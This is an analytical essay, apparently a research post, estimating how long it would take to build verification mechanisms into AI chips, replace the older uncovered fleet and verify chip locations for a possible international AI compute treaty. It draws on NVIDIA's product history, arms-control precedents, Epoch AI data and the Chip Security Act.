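The logic design for NVIDIA's Feynman chips is probably freezing about now. The freeze could be earlier, since the nine-month figure comes from a project that its makers advertised as unusually fast. NVIDIA might still add a small block that was already designed and tested, but no attack-resistant block for counting operations exists. The LessWrong post that named Feynman as the earliest possible generation appeared before the Rubin launch.

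A change that takes 31 to 39 months would be ready between July 2029 and March 2030. The first new architecture after that is Feynman's successor, due around 2030 if NVIDIA keeps to its two-year schedule. The change might ship earlier in an improved version of Feynman in 2029, though TrendForce noted in 2025 that NVIDIA had not confirmed one. Old chips would still take years to drop out of use after that.

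One way to make the change sooner is to put the verification logic on a separate small die inside the chip's package, which Petrie and Aarne call a guarantee chiplet. Feynman will use stacked dies and custom memory, so its package will already combine several parts. A chiplet could have its own design schedule, but the main chip's design would still have to include connections for it before the freeze.

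The other option is for a government to make NVIDIA delay Feynman. This would be expensive for NVIDIA, which now earns more than $100 billion a quarter from data centers. During the delay, the factories would presumably also keep making Rubin chips without the mechanism.

For a change to the main die, NVIDIA's record supports the upper half of Petrie and Aarne's range of one to four years. It gives little support to the bottom of the CNAS range, eighteen months, because that is barely enough time for a fast project to reach tape-out, before the factory has made any wafers.

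### Confidential computing on NVIDIA chips

NVIDIA's confidential computing is the closest precedent, since it put attestation into the same kind of chip that a treaty would cover. Researchers at Microsoft published Graviton, a design for a GPU with this sort of protection, in 2018. NVIDIA announced the H100, its first GPU with full confidential computing, in March 2022, and the chip shipped that autumn. The feature also needed software, which NVIDIA released in early access in the summer of 2023 and made generally available in April 2024. Microsoft opened Azure's confidential H100 machines to all customers in September 2024.

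The hardware was in data centers for about 18 months before the software to use it was generally available. Firmware, drivers, the server's main processor and the attestation service all had to work together, and the companies responsible for them had their own schedules. A treaty mechanism would have the same problem, and estimates that end when the chip is ready omit this delay.

Extending protection beyond a single chip took longer. Azure's first machines had one H100 each, but developers train large models on thousands of chips that constantly exchange data. Hopper did not encrypt traffic on NVLink, the fast connection between GPUs. Blackwell added that encryption, and Rubin extends the protected area to a whole rack of 72 GPUs and their main processors. According to NVIDIA, the rack can attest to its state as one system, and eleven cloud providers, including Microsoft and CoreWeave,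 are adopting the company's confidential computing. The first of these racks shipped four and a half years after the H100's announcement and eight years after the Graviton design.

Integration took the longest, first with software and then with the connections between chips. The engineering closely resembles that of treaty hardware, but the goal was easier. NVIDIA controlled the design, had customers willing to pay for it and did not need a rival government's approval. The company calls the rack "tamper-proof", but it means only that attestation would reveal altered software or settings, a much weaker standard than CNAS's.

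It is also hard to say when "wide use" began. A cloud provider that adopts the feature runs it only for customers who ask, so eleven providers could have it running on a large share of computing power or a very small one.

### OpenTitan and Caliptra

A verification device needs a root of trust, a small trusted processor that holds the keys and checks the firmware. OpenTitan is an open-source design for one, which Google announced in November 2019 with the non-profit company lowRISC and several other partners. Caliptra is an open-source block that does a similar job and that chip companies can build into a larger chip. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) name both as examples of designs that rival states might be able to adopt.

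The OpenTitan group froze its first chip design in June 2023, three years and seven months after the project's announcement. The partners announced working chips in February 2024, and a year later Google announced that the manufacturer Nuvoton had started making the production version. The project took a little over five years from announcement to production, and design and checking before the freeze took about two thirds of that time. The first products to use the chip were ordinary computers.

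The project also had a head start, because Google already had its own Titan security chips. But it had no deadline, and its partners wanted a chip that outsiders could inspect and reuse, so they wrote documentation and tests that a company would skip for an internal product. Aarne and Petrie say that such open projects usually have limited resources, which governments and philanthropists could easily change. A treaty project with more money might well take less than three and a half years.

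AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA presented Caliptra in October 2022, and the first full version of its design followed in 2024. Two years is quick, but Caliptra is only one block of logic within a chip. Each company still has to fit it into a product, freeze that product's design, and have it manufactured. By the durations above, a block that became available in 2024 would reach buyers in 2026 or 2027. The wait for a suitable host chip is likely to be longer than the time spent developing the block.

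Both projects support shorter estimates, because much of their work would not have to be repeated. But neither design counts an AI chip's operations or checks what it is training, and neither includes an enclosure that senses tampering. A FlexHEG processor may also have to inspect everything that enters and leaves an AI chip, and Ansari points out that the published designs don't establish how much this would slow the chip. Aarne and Petrie expect the logic to be easier to adapt than the physical protection, which they think may need a new joint design because engineers have less established science to rely on.

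### Monitoring equipment in arms control

Unlike these chip projects, treaty monitoring equipment had to satisfy a hostile government. For example, the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the longer-range SS-25, which the Soviets assembled at a plant in Votkinsk. An SS-20 could have left the plant hidden in an SS-25's closed canister, so the United States wanted to X-ray the canisters at the gate without learning more about the SS-25 than it needed to.

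The United States and the Soviet Union signed the treaty in December 1987, and it took effect in June 1988. A month later, American inspectors began work at the gate of the Soviet missile plant, relying on measurements and the right to open a few canisters a year. Their X-ray scanner, called CargoScan, was not ready until early 1990, a little over two years after the signing. Even then, Soviet officials sent several missiles out unscanned that March because of a dispute over how the Americans would operate the scanner.

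X-ray imaging was an old technology, so the slow part was integration, which meant building the machine for this one site and settling what its pictures could show. As in AI verification, the owner was suspected of cheating and had real secrets to protect. But the scale was much smaller, with one scanner at one gate, and nobody had to change the missiles. Two years is a plausible minimum for agreed equipment that uses existing technology. It is also encouraging that the inspectors started before the equipment arrived, since this shows that people can do some of the verification in the meantime.

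The monitoring network of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty shows how long it can take to install equipment in many places. The treaty opened for signature in September 1996 and specifies 337 facilities around the world, most of them stations that listen for explosions or sample the air for radioactive material. An international group of scientists had worked on the seismic part since 1976 and had run several global trials. The treaty's organisation certified the first stations in 2000. It had certified roughly half of the facilities after ten years and about 90% after 25 years.

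After signature, installing equipment at all the stations took by far the longest. Every station needed a site survey, an agreement with the host country, construction and testing, and many were on remote islands or in polar regions. Detectors for radioactive xenon, a gas that can leak from underground nuclear tests, were among the least developed equipment in 1996 and also came late. An international trial of them began in 1999, and the first one at a station was certified in 2010.

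AI verification hardware would probably take less time to deploy than the test-ban treaty's monitoring network did. Data centers have roads, power and technicians, and a few companies own many of the largest ones. The treaty has also never entered into force, so its organisation was not working to an urgent deadline. But the seismic stations were built after twenty years of joint trials, and AI verification has had no similar head start.

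### Proving that a chip matches its design

INF inspectors could compare a missile canister with a drawing, but a chip is harder to check. Suppose the United States and China agree on an open design for a verification chip, and a factory in Taiwan makes it. China could read the whole design and still not know whether the chips match it, because someone could have altered the layout after the review, changed the masks, or replaced chips on the way to the data center. The United States would have the same worry if the factory were in China.

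Ilhan, Withers and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing*, survey possible attacks on chips from design through manufacturing, and the countermeasures against them. They conclude that no single technique gives enough protection, and recommend several layers of checks, with the strictest for chips where a successful attack would do the most damage. They also propose having neutral outside bodies carry out the checks, and sharing factory data in ways that keep trade secrets private, because chip makers guard their processes.

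Aarne and Petrie describe what such layers could look like for a FlexHEG processor. Factory machines could be set up so that they can't make any other design without an international representative's approval. Inspectors from each bloc would be on site, along with cameras. A party other than the manufacturer would test every chip. Chips would be randomly assigned to testing facilities, and devices to customers. Perhaps one device in a thousand, chosen at random, would go through much more thorough tests, including attempts to break in and detailed imaging of the chip.

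If testers sample a fraction p of devices and n devices are bad, the chance that the sample contains at least one bad device is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at 1/1000, that chance is about 10% for 100 bad devices, 63% for 1,000 and 95% for 3,000. Sampling is therefore a good defence against a cheat who needs thousands of chips for a secret training run, but it does little against one who needs a single compromised device, for instance to steal a model's weights. Using these figures as detection rates assumes that testers recognise the bad devices they examine.

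A full microscope check of a leading AI chip is not a routine test. At a resolution of one nanometre per pixel, a microscope has to record a trillion pixels for every square millimetre. At two microseconds per pixel, imaging one square millimetre of a single layer takes about 23 days. The H100's die measures 814 square millimetres, so one microscope would need about 50 years per layer, and the chip has more than a dozen layers. Laboratories could save time by using many microscopes or examining only selected areas. Chips from the older 130-nanometre generation have much larger features, so a microscope can image a square millimetre of one layer in less than a day.

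This supports Harack and colleagues' preference for separate devices made in an older factory. Those devices could then undergo the strictest of Ilhan and colleagues' checks. The AI chip could stay largely unexamined if such a device controlled all the data entering and leaving the chip, as in the "interlock" design that Petrie and Aarne favour.

The time all this adds depends mostly on whether the rivals accept an existing design. If governments start early, they can prepare factory oversight while engineers are still designing the chip, so it need not cause a delay. Testing and imaging the first samples would probably take some months. If the testers found something suspicious, correcting it would require new masks and another four to seven months of fabrication and packaging.

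Rivals would have to agree on the design before the freeze, and that could take longer than any of these steps. For an AI chip that ships in autumn 2030, the freeze would fall around the end of 2028, about two years from now. Rivals might make that date if they adapted OpenTitan or Caliptra. If they insisted on a new design and took as long as the OpenTitan group did, they would finish in mid-2030 and have to wait for the 2032 generation. So the need for mutual trust could add between a few months and about two years.

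Aarne and Petrie suggest that the blocs could avoid some of the arguing if each supplied its own processor, built to the same specification. The device would lock itself if the two processors gave different answers. The blocs could design their processors in parallel, but they would still have to agree on the part that compares the answers and the enclosure around it. Aarne and Petrie expect an international body to adopt an interim standard, based on existing technology, that is merely better than nothing.

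Commercial customers are starting to ask for better evidence about chips too. SEMI's *Silicon Provenance* (2026) reports a proposal by Prabhu Jayanna of AMD for records that prove where a device came from, how its maker built it, and whether anyone has altered it since. Such records could save treaty inspectors some work, but a rival will not trust them if only the manufacturer writes them.

*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* describes a design that does not need chips that both sides trust. Its devices could in principle be built from off-the-shelf parts and attached to existing AI hardware. Inspectors would have to control access to the building and check that technicians had installed and wired the devices correctly, but they would not have to examine the silicon in depth. The design would avoid the wait for a new chip generation, but every data center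 would need guards and inspectors.

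## How fast new chips displace the installed fleet

When a manufacturer first ships chips with built-in verification, nearly all of the world's AI computing power will be in older chips without it. How quickly the share in chips with verification rises then depends mostly on how fast the fleet is growing. Most published estimates of that growth trace back to one research institute, Epoch AI.

### The growth of the fleet

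Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a database of shipments, measures computing power in H100-equivalents. It divides the 8-bit operations a chip can perform per second by the H100's figure, so a B300, one of NVIDIA's newer chips, counts as about 2.5. Real performance can differ from these specifications. Chip makers rarely say how many chips they sell, so Epoch AI infers the numbers from revenue, prices and analysts' reports. Most of its estimates could be too high or too low by a factor of about 1.5.

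The total had passed 15 million H100-equivalents by January 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*. It was 20.2 million by the end of March, according to Epoch AI's June analysis, *Largest AI Data Center*.

The often-quoted ten-month doubling time for the fleet comes from early 2025, when Epoch AI estimated that the total computing power of NVIDIA's chips had grown by a factor of 2.3 a year since 2019. Epoch AI started from a list of known data centers, which accounted for about a fifth of what customers had spent on these chips, and assumed that the rest of the money had bought the same mix of chips. It then subtracted chips that had probably failed. It left out Google's chips for lack of data, although it thought they might provide about as much computing power as NVIDIA's.

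Epoch AI's January 2026 estimate, which also covered chips from Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei, gave a growth factor of 3.3 a year, or a doubling every seven months. It starts in 2022, so it includes the surge after ChatGPT's release, when quarterly sales of computing power grew about sixfold in a year. Epoch AI's October 2026 estimate starts in 2024 and gives a doubling every nine months. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports a similar rate for the year to November.

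| Epoch AI estimate | What it measures | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | NVIDIA's installed computing power since 2019 | 2.3× | 10 months |
| January 2026 | Computing power sold each quarter since 2022 | 3.3× | 7 months |
| October 2026 | Computing power sold each quarter since 2024 | 2.5× | 9 months |
| November 2026 | Computing capacity over one year | 2.6× | About 9 months |

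The best current estimate is that the fleet doubles every nine months. Two of the estimates are for sales, but if sales grow at a steady rate, the fleet eventually grows at the same rate. If the fleet has grown by a factor of 2.6 a year since March, it now stands at about 38 million H100-equivalents. Growth may be slowing further. Epoch AI found some evidence of this in October, but it was not statistically significant and could have reflected a lull before NVIDIA's Rubin chips arrived.

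### How long a design stays in frontier use

Epoch AI has also measured how long companies keep using a chip design to train frontier models, defined as models that were among the ten largest by training compute when they came out. For each design, it counted the time from the chip's release to the publication of the last frontier model trained on it. It left out designs used to train a frontier model in the previous seven months, because companies might use them again. The median was 2.7 years for all twelve remaining designs and 3.9 years for the five that were at least as new as NVIDIA's V100. The second figure is more relevant to today's industrial training runs, but five designs is a very small sample, and their lifespans ranged from 2.3 to 4.5 years.

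Petrie and Aarne take their 2.7 to 3.9 years for displacement from these medians. However, they count from the launch of the new generation, while Epoch AI counted from the release of the old chip. Suppose NVIDIA launches a generation without verification, then one with verification two years later. If the first generation stays in frontier use for 3.9 years after its release, it drops out 1.9 years after the second one launches. With that two-year gap and Epoch AI's starting point, displacement would take 0.7 to 1.9 years, and Petrie and Aarne's total would fall from 3.7–7.9 years to 1.7–5.9 years.

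The shorter range would suit an agreement that applied only to what leading companies do openly. But a chip that companies have replaced may still be useful to a government that wants to cheat. Epoch AI also looked at a wider set of notable models and found one chip design still in use 6.5 years after its release. The covered share is therefore a better measure of displacement than frontier use for a treaty between rivals.

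### Calculating the covered share

Suppose that from some date, called time zero, every new chip carries a working mechanism, and that all the old chips stay in use. Let S be the fleet's computing power at time zero and d its doubling time. After a time t, the fleet has grown to S × 2^(t/d), of which S is still in old chips. The uncovered share is S divided by the whole fleet, or 2^(−t/d), so the covered share is

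1 − 2^(−t/d)

If the fleet doubles every ten months, new chips make up 50% of it after 10 months, 90% after about 33 and 99% after about 66. Going from 90% to 99% takes as long as reaching 90%, because each tenfold cut in the older chips' share takes about 3.3 doublings.

| Growth after time zero | Months to 50% | Months to 90% | Months to 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling every 7 months | 7 | 23 | 47 |
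| Doubling every 9 months | 9 | 30 | 60 |
| Doubling every 10 months | 10 | 33 | 66 |
| Doubling every 18 months | 18 | 60 | 120 |
| Sales stay flat | 13 | 117 | More than 1,200 |

With a nine-month doubling time, the covered share would be about 92% after 2.7 years and 97% after 3.9. So Petrie and Aarne's range is reasonable for an agreement that needs somewhat more than 90% coverage, despite the problem with how they read the lifespan data. The forecast in *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?* used a growth factor of 1.65 a year, lower than any Epoch AI has measured. At that rate, 90% coverage would take about four and a half years.

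The spread of NVIDIA's Hopper generation, which includes the H100, provides a check on the formula. In Epoch AI's early 2025 data, Hopper provided 3% of NVIDIA's installed computing power in the first quarter of 2023, 49% a year later and 77% in the last quarter of 2024. Counting from the first quarter of 2023 with a ten-month doubling time, the formula gives 77% after 21 months, which matches the data. It gives 56% after 12 months, which is too high because total computing power grew by a factor of only about 1.9 that year, instead of the 2.3 implied by a ten-month doubling time.

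Time zero also comes later than the first shipment, since factories need time to switch over. Blackwell made up about 95% of the computing power NVIDIA sold in the third quarter of 2025, less than a year after volume shipments began, according to Epoch AI's figures. But Google, Amazon and AMD have their own schedules. If Feynman's successor carried the mechanism from autumn 2030 and every other maker had switched by mid-2031, coverage would reach 90% around the end of 2033.

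### Why a slump in chip sales delays coverage

The covered share rises quickly only because sales keep growing, so new chips soon outnumber old ones. If buyers stopped increasing their orders at time zero, sales would stay at the rate that goes with a nine-month doubling time, and factories would produce as much computing power as the whole old fleet every 13 months. The covered share would reach 50% after 13 months, but 90% coverage requires nine times as much new computing power as old, which would take 117 months, or almost ten years. If sales halved at time zero, 90% coverage would take almost twenty years.

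Epoch AI assumes that AI chips last five years on average, although estimates in its sources range from three years to more than nine. In a long slump in chip sales, the share of chips with verification hardware would rise mainly because old chips failed or were retired, so it would depend on how long owners could keep their old machines running.

A slowdown is quite possible. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that investors will want to see returns before each large increase in spending, and that those returns will take longer to arrive as projects get longer. Petrie and Aarne point out that if the current trend continued beyond 2030, chips would need a significant share of the world's electricity.

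The agreement could itself cause a slump in chip sales, because companies would have less reason to buy chips if a treaty capped their training runs. *How to Catch a GPU* compares eight proposals, two of which would also cap chip production. A production cap makes sense before time zero, because it stops the uncovered fleet from growing. After time zero, it mostly blocks chips that have the mechanism, so the old ones keep a large share of the fleet for longer.

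### What the old chips can still do

The main objection to relying on new chips is that the old, uncovered chips keep running even when most of the fleet is covered. Their share falls because the fleet grows. Better algorithms also let the same chips do more each year.

The size of this effect depends on how fast algorithms improve. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed to train a language model to a given level of performance had been halving about every eight months. Suppose that rate continues and an agreement bans training runs above 10²⁷ operations, the strict limit in two of the proposals in *How to Catch a GPU*. A cluster of 100,000 H100s, each performing 10¹⁵ operations per second, would reach that limit in just under four months.

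Thirty months after time zero, coverage is 90%. By then, better algorithms have cut the computing power needed to train a model of the same ability by a factor of about 13, so 7,400 H100s could train it in the same four months. After 60 months, coverage is 99% and about 550 H100s would be enough. If time zero were today, the old fleet would contain about 38 million H100-equivalents, so a cheater would need one in 5,000 of them after 30 months and one in 70,000 after 60.

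The eight-month figure is based on models released up to 2023, and progress may be faster now. It is especially fast for running finished models. *Epoch AI's top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that the best open models that fit on a single consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the frontier on several benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?*, from 2026, predicts that smaller and cheaper models will quickly match today's frontier.

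Aarne and Petrie reply that algorithms that help someone with a few old chips also help those with the most computing power, who therefore stay ahead. The leaders can use their better models to defend against whatever weaker models make possible. Aarne and Petrie conclude that an agreement only has to govern the frontier as it moves, and doesn't need to keep capabilities below a fixed limit forever.

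This argument is convincing for an agreement that lets development continue under safety rules. It is much weaker for one that stops development at some level, because the compliant parties stop advancing while a cheater with old chips catches up and passes them. Such a treaty would have to keep lowering its compute limit as algorithms improved, or slow the research that improves them. *How to Catch a GPU* mentions both options but doesn't estimate how much research restrictions would help.

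### Chips that nobody has traced

Uncovered chips are less of a problem if inspectors know where they are, and outsiders can already trace most of the fleet to its owners. *How to Catch a GPU*, by Koopmanschap and Barten, reports that Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million frontier AI chips, or 78%, to the companies that own them. Another 1.12 million belonged to owners in China, and 3.36 million to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace much of the remainder and leave about a million chips unaccounted for, which would set a rough upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster.

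The 20.2 million figure is in H100-equivalents, so the number of physical chips is different. A million H100-equivalents could be about 400,000 B300s, which would be easier to hide than a million H100s.

Knowing who owns a chip doesn't reveal which building it is in. Koopmanschap and Barten found that Epoch AI's known sites held only 15% of the total. Epoch AI's own figure was 26% at the end of March, and by September its map covered an estimated 44% of global AI computing power at 86 sites, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Its researchers made this large improvement in six months while relying on satellite images, permits and other public records. Governments could do better, since they have intelligence agencies and a treaty would require owners to declare their chips.

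Small sites are much harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can reliably spot data centers above about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, because data centers that large need big, distinctive cooling plants. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same sort of chillers as a hospital or hotel, and one with 100 fits in a 12-metre shipping container. The 7,400 chips in the example above would be too few for satellites to detect reliably. Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out secret clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 chips if the owner was actively hiding the site.

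Manufacturers' sales records would help inspectors find chips, but they would list smuggled chips under the wrong owner. Epoch AI's estimates of smuggling into China draw mainly on indictments and press reports, so they depend partly on which smugglers were caught.

### Chips designed and made in China

The covered-share formula assumes that every new chip carries the mechanism. A mandate on American designers would not achieve this, because Huawei and other Chinese companies design their own AI chips. Epoch AI's figures show that Huawei sold about 132,000 of the 3.9 million H100-equivalents sold worldwide in the third quarter of 2025, or roughly 3%. The total Chinese share is somewhat higher, because the data include no other Chinese maker.

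If a fraction u of new computing power never carries the mechanism, the covered share after time t becomes (1 − u) × (1 − 2^(−t/d)), where d is the doubling time. With u at 3.4% and a nine-month doubling time, coverage takes 35 months to reach 90% instead of 30. It never reaches 99%, because it can't rise above 96.6%.

The global figure understates the gap, because China is the country whose compliance the United States would most want to check. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* reports that Huawei's chips had overtaken NVIDIA's in the share of China's AI computing power they supplied, based on their specifications on paper. A mandate on American designers would therefore miss China's largest supplier. NVIDIA was preparing to sell its H200 in China at the time, which could shift the balance back toward NVIDIA.

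China's total is also uncertain. Koopmanschap and Barten's figure of 1.12 million is about 5.5% of the fleet. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 from customs data that about 10% of the computing power sold since 2022 ended up in China, including Chinese-made chips, and 72% in the United States. The Federal Reserve (2026) describes its figures for China, which also come from Epoch AI, as lower bounds because so little information is public.

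Chinese production is still limited. The think tank IFP, which favors restricting chip exports to China, argues that Huawei cannot make AI chips at scale because the United States and its allies restrict sales of chipmaking equipment. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the capacity of the largest American one. But a treaty has to last for years, and the restrictions give China a strong reason to build up its own industry.

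China could close the gap by joining the agreement and putting the mechanism in its own chips. Its chip makers would then have to go through the same design and production stages as NVIDIA, possibly on a different schedule. Aarne and Petrie point out that the hardware could not stop a country with its own factories from going back to making chips without the mechanism. They expect the parties to keep renegotiating which chips need it.

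### Dealing with the old fleet

Governments could scrap old chips, buy them back, register them, or fit verification devices at existing sites, starting with the largest. Whether engineers can add such devices quickly is a separate problem. The table compares the effects of these options, assuming that all new chips are covered from time zero and that sales stay on a path that would double the fleet every nine months.

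| Measure completed at time zero | Months to 90% | Months to 99% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 60 |
| Scrap half of the old chips | 22 | 51 |
| Scrap 90% of the old chips | 8 | 31 |
| Add devices to 71% of the old computing power | 14 | 44 |

Scrapping is the only one of these measures that deals with algorithmic progress, since better software can't make a destroyed chip more useful. But it has to be very thorough to make much difference. Scrapping half the old fleet brings 90% coverage forward by only eight months, and doing so at time zero would destroy half of the world's AI computing power. Governments could reduce the disruption by scrapping chips as replacements arrived, but then most of the old fleet would still be running in the first year or two.

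A buyback makes scrapping more acceptable to owners. A new B300 costs $43,000 in Epoch AI's price data, or about $17,000 per H100-equivalent. H100s seem to have lost about half their value in two years. At half the B300's price per H100-equivalent, buying the entire March 2026 fleet would cost about $170 billion, less than NVIDIA now earns from data centers in two quarters. This figure is rough. Google's chips cost less to make, but an agreement that made computing power scarce would raise the price of every chip still in use.

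Registration is the quickest option because it needs no new hardware, but it doesn't raise the covered share. Aarne and Petrie propose a census based on chip makers' records, followed by random inspections to check that registered owners still have their chips and aren't running them in large undeclared clusters. Some of the chips could later be sent back for a retrofit. They expect the census to include a very high share of chips fairly easily, because a few multinational companies own most of them. But they admit that a government could make companies falsify their records, and that it would be hard to prove that no secret government data center exists.

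Starting with the largest sites takes advantage of the same concentration of ownership. Epoch AI found that the five largest hyperscalers, the companies that run the biggest cloud data centers, owned 71% of AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Adding devices to all their old chips by time zero would meet both coverage targets 16 months sooner, without destroying anything. Epoch AI also found that the record size for an AI data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024, so technicians may be able to reach more of the fleet with each visit.

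Most of these large sites are in the United States, however, so this approach would tell China much more about American computing than it would tell the United States about Chinese computing. China might welcome that, but American negotiators would probably insist on equal coverage in China, where outsiders know much less about the sites. The approach would also leave until last the smaller owners, whose data centers are the hardest to find.

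Registration should come first, because the other measures all depend on knowing where the chips are. Inspectors could then fit devices at the largest sites and require owners to scrap or power off old chips that the devices could not cover. Aarne and Petrie think this kind of oversight could reduce unaccounted-for computing power to about the level available from other marginal sources, such as consumer graphics cards. That would probably be enough for a limit that only the largest clusters could break, but it would not be enough once a few hundred old chips could train a forbidden model.

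## Location verification in actual use

A registry of old chips helps only if inspectors can tell whether the chips are still where their owners say they are. NVIDIA already offers its customers software that does a version of this check, and it now requires some foreign cloud companies to use it. The US Congress is also close to passing a law on tracking exported chips. Both are meant to catch smugglers, which is easier than verifying a treaty between rivals. But location verification is further along than most of the mechanisms a treaty would need, so its history shows which steps between a proposal and required use take years.

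### How a timing check works

The verifier needs servers in known locations, such as rented machines in Singapore and Tokyo. One server sends the chip a new random number and starts a timer. The chip signs the number with its private key and sends back the signed number. The server then stops the timer and checks the signature, as it would for attestation.

Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 km per millisecond. If the answer arrives 10 milliseconds after the question is sent, the signals travelled at most 2,000 km there and back, so the chip is within about 1,000 km by fibre. Each extra millisecond in the round trip adds 100 km to that limit.

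The check can prove that a chip is inside a circle around the server, but not that it is outside one. This is because the owner can't make signals travel faster, although they can delay the chip's answer. If a smuggler moves a chip from Singapore to Shanghai, about 3,800 km away, a round trip over fibre from the Singapore server will take at least 38 milliseconds, whatever the smuggler does to the network. Relaying messages through a computer in Singapore would only add to the delay. If several servers run the check, the chip must be in the area where their circles overlap.

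The circles are larger in practice than in theory because cables rarely run straight, routers add delay, and the chip takes time to compute its signature. Suppose a chip is 300 km from the server, the cable between them is 450 km long, and the routers and the signature take 3 milliseconds. The round trip takes 7.5 milliseconds, so the verifier can conclude only that the chip is within 750 km. Repeating the test and keeping the fastest answer removes delays from busy networks, but not the fixed delays. The verifier can also measure how long that type of chip takes to sign and subtract it, as long as the owner can't speed the chip up.

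This is usually precise enough to identify a country, but borders are a problem. The Taiwan Strait is about 130 km wide at its narrowest. A server on the Taiwanese shore would need an answer within about 1.3 milliseconds to prove that a chip is on the Taiwanese side, which leaves very little time for routing and signing the answer. A server inside the data center would give the best precision, but the owner could move it along with the chips unless somebody guarded it.

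The 1,000 km figure also depends on signals travelling through ordinary fibre. Radio signals travel through air at nearly 300 km per millisecond, so a state that built a fast radio link could hide a chip up to 1,500 km away and still have it respond within 10 milliseconds. Few smugglers would build such a link, but a treaty verifier should probably use the 1,500 km figure.

All of this assumes that the private key exists only inside the chip, so Scher and Thiergart expected protecting the key to take longer than setting up the timing.

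If a chip never answers, the verifier has no response time from which to judge its location. The verifier therefore needs a list of the chips that should answer and a consequence for those that don't, such as an inspection. According to Reuters, Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and former particle physicist, had a stricter plan, in which regulators would require tracking and also stop chips from booting if they were not properly licensed.

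### NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence

NVIDIA announced its software in December 2025, mainly as an optional service to help data-center operators find overheating chips, wasted power, inconsistent settings and failing parts, rather than as a security product. Reuters reported at the time that the package would also use NVIDIA's servers to show which country a chip was in. The location feature was not yet available and would come to Blackwell chips first, according to APH Networks' *Nvidia Develops Location Tech for Blackwell Chips*.

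The service became generally available in May 2026 as Fleet Intelligence. It is free, and Converge Digest (2026) lists support for the Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations. The customer installs a small program, called an agent, on the machines that host the chips. The agent sends measurements to NVIDIA's cloud, where the customer can see the condition of each chip and, according to TechSpot, its physical location. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the system estimates location from these measurements and communication delays.

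The customer manages the agent, which is fine for finding hardware faults but makes it harder to catch a dishonest customer. Attestation helps because NVIDIA can confirm cryptographically that it is communicating with a genuine chip in an approved state. For a strong location check, the server has to time the signed answer, because timing an ordinary message from the agent would show only how far away the agent's computer was.

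According to Saturn Cloud's *NVIDIA Fleet Intelligence*, attestation in the service works on Blackwell and Vera Rubin but not on the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100. NVIDIA might be able to add support, since H100s do have attestation hardware. For now, an H100's owner can run the agent, but the service gets no signed evidence that the agent is reporting on the right chip.

On 30 November 2026, NVIDIA said it would require "neocloud" providers outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence. Neoclouds are newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips. The tool lets them verify the identity and location of their chips for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US office that enforces export controls. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, NVIDIA had earlier taken a smaller step by requiring cloud providers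 in Southeast Asia to join a monitoring program to qualify as official partners. The new requirement also matters most in that region, since *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) singles out NVIDIA's partners in Malaysia and Singapore.

NVIDIA says the tool covers more than 100,000 data-center GPUs. If they were all H100s, they would make up about 0.3% of the roughly 38 million H100-equivalents in existence, and if they were all B300s, about 0.7%. The fleet is doubling every nine months, so factories add about 100,000 H100-equivalents a day, and the tool's coverage is equal to one to three days of production.

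The new requirement will raise that number, but not to a large share of the world's computing power. Five American hyperscalers own about 71% of the total, and owners in China have at least 5%. Non-US neoclouds therefore own less than a quarter, and probably far less, because the rest also includes chips owned by American neoclouds and AI companies.

### The Chip Security Act

In 2024, Asher Brass and Onni Aarne published one of the first detailed proposals for checking the location of AI chips by response time. Lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to require companies to verify where advanced chips are after export. Foster, a cosponsor, argued that the technology was readily available and that NVIDIA's chips already contained much of it. Independent experts interviewed by Reuters agreed.

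The bill then did not advance until March 2026, when the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a revised version. In July, lawmakers moved to add it to the annual defense bill along with two other export-control measures, and China's government denounced the package as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Adding the measure to the defense bill improves its chances of becoming law because Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century.

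On 3 December Tim Scott, the Republican chair of the Senate Banking Committee, backed the three measures for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include them in the act, and that Scott's was the last approval needed. As of 4 December, the act was on course to become law.

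| Date | Event | Kind of step |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Brass and Aarne publish their proposal | Research |
| May 2025 | Lawmakers introduce the Chip Security Act | Politics |
| December 2025 | NVIDIA announces its optional fleet software | Engineering |
| March 2026 | A House committee passes a revised bill | Politics |
| May 2026 | Fleet Intelligence becomes generally available | Engineering |
| July 2026 | Lawmakers move to add the act to the defense bill | Politics |
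| 30 November 2026 | NVIDIA announces the requirement for non-US neoclouds | Adoption |
| 3 December 2026 | Scott backs the act's inclusion | Politics |
| Around December 2027 | Latest date for the act's main requirement, if it becomes law this month | Adoption |

The May 2025 version of the bill gave the Commerce Department 180 days after enactment to require location verification on exported chips, while the committee's later version gives it one year. Laiba Rehman, a blogger without legal training who compared the two, assumes that pressure from the chip industry explains the change. Rehman also points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026) that one year is a maximum, so Commerce could act sooner.

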